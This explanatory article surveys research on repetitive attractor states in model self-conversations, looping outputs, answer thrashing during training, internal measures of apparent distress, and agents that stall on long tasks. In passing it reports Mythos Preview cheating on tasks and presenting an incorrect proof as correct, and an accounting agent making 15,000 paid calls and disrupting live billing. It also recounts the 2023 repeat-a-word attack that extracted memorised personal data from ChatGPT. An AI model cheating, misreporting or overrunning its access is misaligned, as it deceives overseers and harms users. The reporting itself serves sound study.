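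Differences in method could explain the conflicting findings on Sonnet 4.5. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told both copies to explore any direction "that calls to you", which may encourage a spiritual tone. They also had a model place each stretch of conversation on a six-phase scale, and counted the last two phases, meditative convergence and symbolic compression, as bliss. Anthropic describes its category in terms of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, so a quiet exchange about stillness could easily count as bliss for Lopez-Sola's team but not for Anthropic. A scale that leads up to bliss also can't capture other kinds of endings, such as GPT-5.2's protocols.

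### Repeated words and repeated themes

A conversation that always returns to the same theme isn't necessarily repeating its words. After the February experiments, a reader tried to separate the two by compressing the published transcripts. The results below show how many times smaller each file became, so a higher number means more repetition. (This is the inverse of the compression ratio introduced earlier.)

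| Transcripts | Times smaller |
|---|---|
| Six pairs of different models | 3–4 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each with its own copy | 10–12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with its own copy | 12–15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with its own copy | 34 |
| OLMo models at various stages of training | 15–57 |
| Trinity Large with its own copy | 57 |

The files from Trinity, Arcee's open model, and several versions of OLMo, an open research model, compressed much more than those from GPT-5.2 and Claude, so Trinity and these versions of OLMo must have repeated a great deal of text word for word. Readers of the transcripts could see that GPT-5.2 and Claude also repeated themselves, but mostly in themes or forms.

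The figures are only a rough guide, because compression also depends on a file's length and format. Those differences may explain as much of the gap between mixed pairs and most self-conversations as what the models wrote. A long exchange of identical emoji would also barely affect the figures, since the emoji take up so little space.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, measured words and meaning separately. They put three copies of a model together with no topic or task for 1,000 rounds, and did this three times for each of five models. They divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and used another model to turn each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *eₜ* is the embedding of block *t*, the distance in meaning from the start of the conversation is

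*Dₜ* = 1 − cos(*eₜ*, *e₁*).

A distance of 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and higher values mean they differ more. The copies kept using new words throughout, but the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192. Kong and colleagues call this "semantic collapse".

The conversations seem to have been narrow from early on, although the word "collapse" suggests that they became much narrower over time. A separate measure of variety in meaning fell by only 0.020 between the early and late stages. On a similar test, Reddit discussions of matching topics and length scored 0.313 higher than the models' conversations. People on Reddit bring in news, experiences and disagreements from outside, whereas three copies of one model can draw only on their training and each other's messages.

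Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including other prompts, larger groups, mixtures of models and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably made the conversations more varied in meaning while keeping them coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4 use about 36 times as many different words, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The high-temperature text was probably close to nonsense, and the embedding model may represent different blocks of nonsense similarly. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed moderate improvements.

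A single model that kept continuing from its own output levelled off in the same way, so this kind of narrowing doesn't require a conversation partner. This is consistent with the cycles that appear when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own text.

### Does the model or the topic decide the ending?

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one copy arguing in favor and the other against. They also tested 17 pairs of different models.

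The researchers turned each message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic. On average, the self-conversations started close together and then moved towards a different region for each model. The same happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

Ko and Geiping also calculated a score to show that the regions are separate. For a given model, *W* is the average squared distance of its final messages from their own center, and *d*² is the average squared distance between those messages and the final messages of the nearest other model. The score is

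*S* = *d*² / *W*.

They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. Every model passes, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08, but the test is too easy. Suppose two models' final messages both lie at positions 1 and 3 on a line. The center is 2, so *W* is 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so *d*² is 2 and the score is 2, even though the sets are identical. In general, if *D* is the distance between the two centers and *W′* is the other model's spread, then

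*S* = 1 + (*D*² + *W′*) / *W*,

which can never be below 1. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separate regions than this score.

Subtracting the topic average removes much of the topic's influence before the comparison, so the analysis can't show that the topic stops mattering. It does suggest that each model ends debates in a recognisable way across many topics.

In mixed pairs, the two models' final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved further towards its partner's usual ending than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have with its own copy and 1 means it moves all the way to its partner's usual ending, they averaged 0.67 and 0.27 respectively. Models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual ending, so a mixed conversation isn't simply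 an average of two self-conversations.

Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does when debating a copy of itself. Anthropic found the same habit in its free conversations, where the exchange was the main subject in 50% of Haiku 4.5's runs. Two teams found this trait using very different prompts, which is good evidence that it comes from the model and not from the experiment.

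### What "attractor" means here

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push. The experiments give reasonable evidence of the first property, since many of these models reach similar states from different prompts, topics and random seeds.

There is less evidence about what happens after an attempt to push a conversation out of its pattern. GPT-5.2 returned to decision procedures even though its prompt banned them, and Kong and colleagues' random disturbances had no lasting effect. A large enough push can still move a system out of an attractor. In a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok, the two models invented a color and a set of rituals to honor it. Claude then stopped to point out that they seemed to be stuck in a pattern. Grok agreed, but the two soon drifted into exchanging symbols.

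Thirty turns may also be too few to tell a lasting state from a passing stage. Ko and Geiping call their regions "attractor-like" as an analogy. A direct test would be to wait until two copies of a model reach their usual ending, insert an ordinary request such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, and let them continue for another 30 turns. If they finish the task and return to discussing the cosmos, the conversation tends toward that ending, but if they keep discussing spreadsheets, the ending was probably a passing stage.

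### Small biases and feedback

One possible explanation, from Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten), is that Claude has a slight tendency towards spiritual subjects, too small to notice in a normal answer. When two copies talk, each responds to text that already has this tendency and adds a little more. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth would be nearly 19 times as effusive as the starting point (1.05⁶⁰ ≈ 18.7). Alexander compares this to asking an image generator to reproduce the same picture hundreds of times, which turned the people in it into grotesque racial caricatures.

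He suggests that the tendency comes from Anthropic training Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the character who best fits this description is "kind of a hippie".

The changes between Claude generations fit the idea of a compounding bias. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's, and the bliss endings that Anthropic counted had also disappeared by then. The idea also fits the fact that conversations that ended after seven turns didn't reach bliss.

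The explanation's weakness is that it can fit almost any ending. If two copies had ended up discussing trains, one could say the model had a slight bias towards trains. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure a model's tendencies in single answers and use them to predict how its self-conversations will end before running them.

### A return to the base model?

Another idea is that a long, strange conversation is so unlike anything in a model's post-training that its assistant behavior fades, and it acts more like a base model and repeats itself. Researchers can test this with OLMo because its developers have published checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different stages of training. Its post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next come preference training, which teaches it to favor better answers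 over worse ones, and then reinforcement learning.

The team behind the February experiments ran self-conversations with a series of these checkpoints, using the same five prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, they found:

| Stage of training | Self-conversations |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Repeated lists of what an assistant is for, sometimes with a growing chain of postscripts |
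| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Verbatim loops from all five prompts |
| Preference training | More varied subjects, with some loops |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | The richest content, including physics, gene editing and deep-sea animals |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Calm, almost empty exchanges from four of the five prompts |

The worst loops came some way into supervised fine-tuning, which counts against the idea that loops are a return to the base model, because more post-training should then make them rarer. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed a similar pattern. Its transcripts compressed 22-fold after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 46-fold after 43,000. The wording of the loops also counts against the idea, because the copies were repeating polite offers of help, which an assistant learns in post-training.

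The evidence is thin, though, because the comparison left out the base model and included only five conversations per checkpoint. Four sets of transcripts from the 32-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 shrank 17-, 24-, 43- and 54-fold, so a difference between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance or a change in settings. The drop in repetition after preference training is more convincing, because the transcripts from every later checkpoint of that model shrank less than 18-fold.

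### Two assistants and no user

The OLMo results fit better with the view that post-training creates habits that work with a human user but not with another assistant. An assistant learns to reply to every message and often to offer further help. When both sides do this, each offer produces another offer. In one conversation, two copies of GPT-5.2, neither of which had a career, kept asking each other for career details so they could tailor a plan.

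Researchers had one copy of the model play the user, but this did not solve the problem, which suggests that the missing user was not the only cause. Two copies of Grok went from spreadsheet advice to an increasingly frantic mixture of fantasy football, video games and beer. Copies of Claude said goodbye in more inventive ways, such as by describing a laptop closing.

To test the role of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter whoever it is talking to, Kong and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. This reduced its bias towards compliance by 58%, but the conversations didn't become more varied. They were no more varied with two "uncensored" models, which hobbyists had trained to refuse less. These results suggest that neither sycophancy nor safety training is solely responsible. Post-training in general could still be a cause, because all of these models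 had been through some form of it.

Models may fall into repetition even without an invitation to talk freely. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes conversations between two different models that started from a single sentence, with no prompts or system instructions. Many became repetitive, though a limit of 50 tokens cut sentences off partway, which may have affected the results.

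### Do the endings show what models prefer?

When no user steers the conversation, its direction might reveal what a model likes. Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations with itself, and the model described them as joyous and said they ought to continue. This is weak evidence, because a model that writes enthusiastically about consciousness will probably write enthusiastically about a transcript on the same subject.

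When copies of Opus 4 could leave the conversation, they usually did so before reaching the bliss state, which suggests that they weren't seeking it out. They may also have left out of habit, since assistants learn to wrap up politely. For much of their conversations, copies of Mythos Preview wrote as if they wanted to stop.

Anthropic leaves open whether the endings reflect something like personality or just a trained style. A better test of preference would let each copy choose at every turn between continuing, changing the subject and ending the conversation. It would also need to vary the order and wording of these options, so that researchers don't mistake a habit of picking the first one for a preference.

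## What do loops reveal about a model's training?

If a model finishes an answer and then writes "Happy to help!" two hundred times, a reader might conclude that something in its training caused the loop, that its training data contained the phrase, or that the model felt cheerful. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Training sets all of a model's parameters, so in a trivial sense it causes everything the model does. A claim about what caused a loop is informative only if it names a change, such as different examples or rewards, that would have prevented the loop. Some evidence of this kind exists, since models with less access to repeated phrases during training repeated themselves much less. Tracing a loop's words to training data implies that the model learned from that text or something very like it, whereas attributing the loop to an inner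 state requires something in the model beyond the words, which could be there even if the model wrote something else.

### What models repeat when nobody gives them a topic

Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models in four families, ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each output started from one of 36 short prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. The researchers used no chat template, set a limit of 4,096 tokens, and sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.9. The overall loop rate was 6.8%, but family rates ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's.

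All the models had the same prompts and settings, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Training data isn't necessarily the cause, because the model families also differ in size and design, and some may be more affected than others by the lack of a template.

The families also repeated different things. The percentages below are shares of each family's looping outputs:

| Family | Average length of repeated phrase | Assistant phrases | Answer formatting | Chinese text |
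|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 250 characters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama | 218 characters | 14.6% | 4.5% | under 0.9% |
| DeepSeek | 143 characters | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 42 characters | 26.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.9% |

Assistant phrases include "feel free to" and "let me know", and answer formatting includes phrases like "final answer is". GPT-OSS had such short loops because it mostly repeated formatting. Three strings, the most common of them an empty code block, made up 59.5% of its repeated phrases. In one output, it kept telling a nonexistent user that they were welcome and wishing them a fantastic day. Two-thirds of the Qwen loops with assistant phrases also contained emoji, while none of the GPT-OSS ones did.

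Post-training, which all 16 models had been through, is the most obvious source of the assistant phrases, but pretraining could also have supplied them. People end letters with "best regards", and recent web text contains plenty of chatbot output. Comparing each model with its base model would show whether the phrases were there before post-training, but the study included no base models. The same comparison is missing for the OLMo checkpoints, which repeated polite offers of help.

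Loops are also a biased sample of what a model has learned. Self-reinforcement is strongest for text that was already probable, so stock phrases are more likely than unusual sentences to start looping. A sign-off could therefore make up a quarter of a model family's loops but only a tiny part of its training data.

Even normal output is a poor guide to what a model knows. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its outputs, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on tests of legal knowledge. They also found that each model family has a recognisable style. After they removed the loops, a simple classifier could identify the family from a single output 80.4% of the time, but the exact model only 49.6% of the time. This suggests that what models in a family share, including much of their training, strongly influences what they write.

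### Memorised or invented?

One looping output from DeepSeek contained a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt", a common format for storing chatbot conversations as training examples. Kwon and Zou say the model may have memorised the example or made up a new one in the same format. The labels suggest that DeepSeek's training data included text in this format. But such files are widespread on the public web, so the output doesn't show that the developer deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers.

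The same question applies to links to personal accounts. Some loops repeated an invitation to follow somebody on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, with links. Kwon and Zou estimate the rate of personal accounts or email addresses at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were invalid, but in one Llama output both the Facebook and the Instagram links worked in January 2026.

A model can invent an account name that happens to exist, so a working link doesn't prove memorisation. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters, so if three billion accounts had such names, a random string would match one about once in 47,000 tries. But models combine common first names, surnames and numbers, as people do, which makes a match far more likely. An unusual name that works on two sites would be fairly good evidence that the model had seen it, although it could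 have seen it on the person's own page, in a directory or in somebody else's list of links.

In the best-known case of a model reproducing memorised text, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT in 2023 to repeat a single word forever. It did so for a while, then began producing other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was long passages copied exactly from the web, including people's contact details. The researchers showed this by comparing the output with a large collection of web text, and passages that long don't match by chance.

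This is much stronger evidence than a plausible link, but it concerns the memorised passages that appeared when the loop broke down. The user had asked for the loop itself. Later work by Yona and colleagues, described above, explains why a long run of one word can disrupt a model in this way. The case therefore proves that certain passages were in ChatGPT's training data, but it doesn't show why models loop when nobody asks them to.

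The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and ChatGPT later began to refuse or cut short such requests. Blocking a request doesn't remove what a model has memorised, so the same text might still come out in some other way. The finding is about the 2023 version of ChatGPT and doesn't show whether the same request would work on a current model.

Matching the output to a known text remains the best test. Outsiders can't do this properly for most models because developers rarely publish their training data. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could count how often each phrase it loops on appears there, and check whether those phrases are more common in the data than phrases from its normal output.

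### Writing the wrong answer again and again

Another kind of loop appears during training. The model works out one answer, writes a different one, flags the mistake and tries again, sometimes many times. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and described it in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, having also seen it in Opus 4.5.

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. Its working reaches −½*S* = −12, so *S* is 24, but it writes 48. It corrects itself, writes 48 again, switches to capital letters and eventually writes "a demon has possessed me". In its final answer, it derives 24 correctly but gives 48 as the boxed result.

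The right answer is 24, but the training answer key was wrong, and the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong keys. It thinks the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with the model's correct working.

Two measurements of the model's internal activity support this. The first traced the written "48" back to the features that contributed to it, where a feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a concept. One of these was a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The second used a model trained to describe internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at a token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48".

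This is good evidence that the model had memorised 48, because the answer was active before the model started working through the problem. It is weaker evidence that the wrong answer key caused the thrashing. To test that directly, researchers could take two copies of a model from the same point in training, reward one for answering 24 and the other for answering 48, and check whether only the second thrashes.

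Self-reinforcement probably helps keep the loop going. Each failed correction adds another "the answer is 48" to the context, and the model's complaints about the number repeat it too, so the model has more and more copies of the mistake to continue from.

In this case, the loop revealed an error in the training data's answer key, but loops don't always reveal something so specific. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview also thrashed over things like variable names in code, and broadened its explanation from memorised answers to memorised sequences in general.

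Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less common in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct answer, but occasionally gave up and submitted something like an empty list. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to be noticeable in normal use.

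A memorised sequence may not be necessary either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a safeguard meant to stop people from using the model to develop competing AI systems. The first version altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly, and the result resembled answer thrashing, with apparent distress. The interference came from outside, after training. Perhaps what matters is a conflict between a model's working and something that overrides it, whether that is a memorised answer or a safeguard. (The version that Anthropic released didn't increase apparent distress, and the company soon replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model.)

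### More recent models

Later system cards track broader kinds of frustration during training. Claude Opus 4.8 was prone to long stretches of anxious uncertainty. Mythos 5 wasn't, but it had more frustrated outbursts, often with swearing. Frustration became less common in both models as post-training went on. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was still uncertain of the root cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often models settle on an answer and then change their minds at least ten times in a response. This category is wider than thrashing because it includes cases where the model had good reason to be unsure. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of all the models measured. These highly uncertain responses were three to five times as likely as others to express distress.

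Only about 1% of the distress in Mythos 5.1's training came from broken or impossible tasks. The rest came from tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to check. If "broken" includes wrong answer keys, then wrong keys now cause very little of the distress, and difficulty is the main trigger. That fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models loop when they can't find the next step.

The newer Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found few surprises in the section on the model's welfare.

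### "I am a disgrace"

In August 2025, reports spread that Google's Gemini was responding to failed coding attempts with escalating self-criticism. In the best-known example, the model called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually the universe, and it wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Google called this a looping bug and said it was working on a fix.

The number of times Gemini repeated the phrase, 86, is weak evidence of how bad things were for it, because self-reinforcement can keep a phrase going whatever it means. For example, a small Google model kept listing "Volans" as a constellation, and nobody took the repetition as a sign that the model liked Volans.

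Imitation of human writing might explain why Gemini began to insult itself in the first place, which self-reinforcement doesn't. People post furious and self-pitying messages when their code won't work, and many fictional characters despair after repeated failure. When a model has just failed for the tenth time, a similar outburst is a plausible continuation of the text. Post-training could add to this by rewarding models for apologising, though there is no public evidence that it did so here.

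Imitation accounts for the first few sentences of the published output, and self-reinforcement accounts for the rest. Google's description of the output as a bug is reasonable. Neither explanation rules out that something in the model also resembled distress, but the text alone can't show that it did, because a model without any such state could produce the same words.

### Measuring distress

Claude's internal activations provide some evidence besides its text. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during answer thrashing. The same feature was active in many other long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress, and in about 0.5% of training episodes overall. If thrashing occurred in about 0.03% of episodes, the feature was active roughly 15 times as often. So it isn't specific to thrashing, and may respond to difficulty or pressure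 more generally. A separate frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes and also when the model was stuck on a hard integral and kept arriving at *I* = *I*.

Anthropic measured emotion vectors in Mythos Preview and averaged the results over 40 examples of thrashing. Emotion vectors are directions in a model's internal activity associated with words such as "calm" or "outraged". Activity along the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

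The rise began with the first wrong answer, presumably before the model had written anything angry, so the measurements probably don't just reflect angry words already in the text. They could still reflect words the model wrote later, because a model's activity at each step helps determine what it writes next.

Anthropic also tracked these measurements during two long failures. In one, the tool that Mythos Preview used to run commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times, using increasingly unusual workarounds and leaving comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code. Activity for "frustrated" peaked early, while activity for "desperate" built up gradually. Activity for "sorry" rose near the end, as the model wrote and rewrote an apology to the user.

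In the other failure, the model was given an inequality to prove that can't be proved. Activity for "desperate" rose as its attempts failed, then dropped when it settled on proving only a trivial case, in which some of the variables are zero. It still went over that approach 56 times, and activity for "desperate" spiked again during a brief moment of doubt about it. At the end, activity for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

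These emotion-vector measurements track the course of a task quite closely, so they are unlikely to be random noise, but it is harder to say what they measure. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, quotes an objection from a user known as janus that researchers obtained the vectors by asking a model to write stories about characters who felt each emotion. Such a vector might detect an emotion that a model is portraying, whether or not the model has anything like it.

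Mowshowitz also relays anecdotal evidence that sincere and acted anger can differ inside a model. A few users thought that one safety filter on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, reacted when the model became angry in earnest but not when it played an angry character. The filter examined the model's internal activity but wasn't built to detect emotion. The observations come from a few days of informal testing by people with strong views about the model, so they justify a proper experiment but little more.

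In interviews, Mythos 5's measurements showed more joy and less fear when the question included an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team. Mowshowitz thinks the obvious explanation is that training has taught the model to show positive emotions when it recognises a welfare test. But he also suggests that, without the introduction, the model may suspect it is talking to an upset user, and that mentioning a welfare team would remove that worry.

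Asking the model has similar problems. One copy of Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that thrashing was a good candidate for a bad experience, because it involves knowing what is right and being unable to act on it. The argument is clear and deserves a reply on its merits, but it is weak evidence about the model's own experience, because a capable model could make the same argument about any system that fits the description, including one other than itself. When Anthropic looked for the training examples behind Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its own experience, it often found material written to shape the model's character, including material on that subject.

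### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could start by giving a model the same problems, known to cause thrashing, in every run, and telling it in half of the runs to note any errors in flat, technical language. If the emotional activity disappeared along with the outbursts, it probably helped produce them. If it stayed high and still predicted when the model would give up or cheat, imitation of angry people would not explain it well.

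For a second comparison, the model could write a story about a student who keeps writing 48 instead of 24 and gets angrier each time. The story would use the same words without the model itself failing. If the measurements can't distinguish the student's failure from the model's own, they aren't evidence of distress in either case.

Researchers could test how much of the Gemini loop was self-reinforcement by pasting copies of "I am a disgrace" into an unrelated conversation and measuring the probability of another copy. They would then repeat the test with a neutral sentence of the same length and initial probability. If the probabilities rose equally fast, the sentence's meaning would not have affected how long the loop lasted.

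Researchers could learn more about causes by intervening on the model. In the triangle problem, they could suppress the feature for saying "48" and, in separate runs, the activity for "outraged". If only the first change stopped the thrashing, the outrage would be a side effect of the loop. If the second also made the model recover sooner, or try fewer times before giving up, the outrage would be influencing its behavior. Anthropic sometimes saw activity for negative emotions rise before Mythos Preview cheated on a task, which hints at such an influence. But this is only a correlation, and the difficulty of the task might cause both.

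Training experiments could test imitation directly, at least in small models, by removing angry and self-pitying posts from the training data. If this changed what a model writes after repeated failures but not how often it loops, imitation would explain the wording but not the looping.

At best, these experiments could show that a model has an internal state that arises when it fails, lasts for a while and changes what it does next, as distress does in people. They could not show that the model feels anything. Some philosophers would count such a state as a reason for moral concern, while others would want evidence of consciousness, which nobody knows how to get for a language model.

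Developers can act on the loops before settling that question. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion in training transcripts to find and fix badly framed tasks.

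## Why do agents go round in circles on long tasks?

Unlike two copies of a model talking to each other, agents with tools can get new information, but they still get stuck. This can happen even when none of their messages looks like a loop.

### 254 successful queries

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes two such runs at the company Funnel, on an internal platform where agents answered questions about company data. The platform randomly assigned each new task to either the open-weight GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. In one run GLM executed the same database query 113 times, and in another 254 times. The query succeeded every time.

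Catovic gives a cause for one of the two runs. The tool showed only 20 rows of any result, as a preview, and the model was trying to get more. The loop probably went like this:

1. The model sends a query.
2. The tool returns 20 rows and no error.
3. The model notices that it doesn't have all the data and plans to fetch the rest.
4. The obvious way to fetch data is to run the query, so it sends the query again and gets the same 20 rows.

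Each message in this loop is short and complete, and the model ends it with a stop token. The program then runs the query and prompts the model for another message, as it should.

The agent leaves the loop only if the latest result changes its next choice. Although an identical result adds no information about the database, it is evidence that the tool won't show any more rows. A person would conclude this after three or four identical previews. Unless the program had trimmed the context, GLM had far more of them in its context and still stayed in the loop.

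The stalls were extreme cases of GLM's general tendency to make more tool calls than Opus, with an average of 19 per task against 11. GLM also took 14% longer to finish its tasks, even though each model call took 7.8 seconds, against 18.1 for Opus. The two long runs may account for part of these differences. Catovic doesn't report the number of tasks, but if each model had 100, the 367 repeated queries alone would add nearly four calls to GLM's average. He saw similar tendencies in two other open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B.

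### Model, tool or program?

Opus coped with most of the same problems, so GLM was probably part of the cause, but so were the tool and the program around the model. The tool returned a partial result that was easy to mistake for a complete one, and the program ran an identical query hundreds of times without comparing it with the previous one. Fixing any one of the three would probably have ended the loop. Some of Funnel's saved instructions also referred to tables and fields that didn't exist, and a model that follows such an instruction faithfully will fail however well it reasons.

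A more expensive case, which involved no attacker, began with an error instead of a success. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an agent that reconciled anomalies in a financial company's accounts. Churchill (2026) retells the case in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent came across a corrupted null value, which is an entry with no usable content, and called a formatting tool, which failed. It kept trying to force a correction and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

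Here the tool did report a problem. But an error message helps only if the agent can tell from it what to do differently, and a tool that can't format an empty record will presumably fail on the next attempt too. The program had no rule for asking a human after repeated failures.

Fifteen thousand calls an hour is oddly fast, since a model that takes 7.8 seconds per call, like Funnel's GLM, could make only about 460 an hour one after another. The accounting agent was probably making many calls at once, or each step of its reasoning triggered a batch of calls to other paid services. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which fits either explanation. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the report, but all three accounts come from Mandiant, which doesn't name the company.

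### Loops written into the code

Both cases were discovered because somebody noticed a bill or a strange log. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in advance by examining the programs that run agents. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls or other agent steps with no effective condition for stopping. A feedback path is a route through the program that leads back to its own beginning, such as from the model to a tool and back.

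Every agent has such a path, so finding one isn't enough. The researchers' software, IAL-Scan, has to work out whether anything limits it. It does this without running the agent, in a process called static analysis:

1. It reads the source code and translates it into a common vocabulary of model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and updates to stored messages. This is necessary because agent frameworks (the ready-made toolkits that developers build on) express the same thing in different ways. In some of them the loop isn't visible as a loop at all, because the developer only declares that the model may call tools and that results go back to the model.
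2. It draws these pieces as a graph, with arrows for what can lead to what, and finds every group of pieces from which one can follow the arrows and return.
3. It keeps the groups that an agent can actually reach and that either cost money or make the stored text grow with each round.
4. It checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole path.

The last step is the difficult one. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns per attempt, and a second model reviews each attempt and sends it back if it isn't good enough. The ten-turn limit doesn't restrict the number of attempts, so IAL-Scan wouldn't count it as a limit on the cycle of attempts and reviews. It also doesn't count a condition like "continue until the model stops requesting tools", because the model's output then determines whether the loop ends.

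Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub that used any of eight common frameworks. The graph analysis found 340 suspicious loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers read the code for these and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops did have limits, but in places that the software failed to connect with the loop.

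| Type of loop without an effective limit | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| Cycle in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the process | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or restarting an agent | 5 |

One of the retry loops is in a project called LiteRAG. Its planner asks a model for a plan until the program can parse the answer, and it discards any parsing error. If the model then receives the same request again, with no sign of what went wrong, each attempt is an independent draw. With a probability *q* that an answer can't be parsed, the average number of attempts is

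1 / (1 − *q*).

The loop takes 2 attempts on average when *q* is 0.5 and 100 when *q* is 0.99. With greedy decoding, the same request gives the same answer, so the loop either ends on the first attempt or never ends.

Another confirmed case is in a sample assistant published by Nvidia. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no limit on retries. The context grows each time, so each attempt takes more compute than the last.

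"Confirmed" means that the reviewers agreed the code allowed an endless loop, not that they saw one happen. A model might leave such a loop after two rounds in almost every run. The 47 projects are less than 1% of those scanned, but this isn't an estimate of how many agents can loop, because the researchers looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects the software had already flagged. They found seven. Two further runs of the analysis recovered 64 and 60 of the 68 failures, because the language model filtered the same 340 candidates differently each time.

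Funnel's stall might not have counted either, because Hou and colleagues exclude cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. By their definition, a program with a 300-turn limit has an effective bound, even though an agent could run the same query 254 times within it.

### What goes wrong on long runs

Researchers have to read what agents did to learn how common such stalls are. The best-known taxonomy of the failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to a summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent systems and distinguished 14 kinds of failure. Two of these concern stopping. In one, called *step repetition*, an agent repeats steps it has already carried out, and in the other it doesn't recognise that the task is over.

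*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, reports step repetition at 15.7%, failure to recognize when to stop at 12.4%, and premature stopping at 6.2%. These are probably shares of all faults found, not of all runs, because repetition appeared in 59% of the failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 71% of its successful ones.

Repeated steps often aren't stalls, and successful runs may contain more of them because they involve more checking. Still, the models differed, with 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

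Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all these failures, because some come from how the system is organised. The code that Hou and colleagues found supports this for at least some stalls, because the code lacks a limit that a better model wouldn't add.

Long runs can also go wrong more gradually. In Vending-Bench, a test Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent manages a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a small daily fee, over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Each decision is easy, but every model had some runs that collapsed, often after the agent misread a delivery date and tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived.

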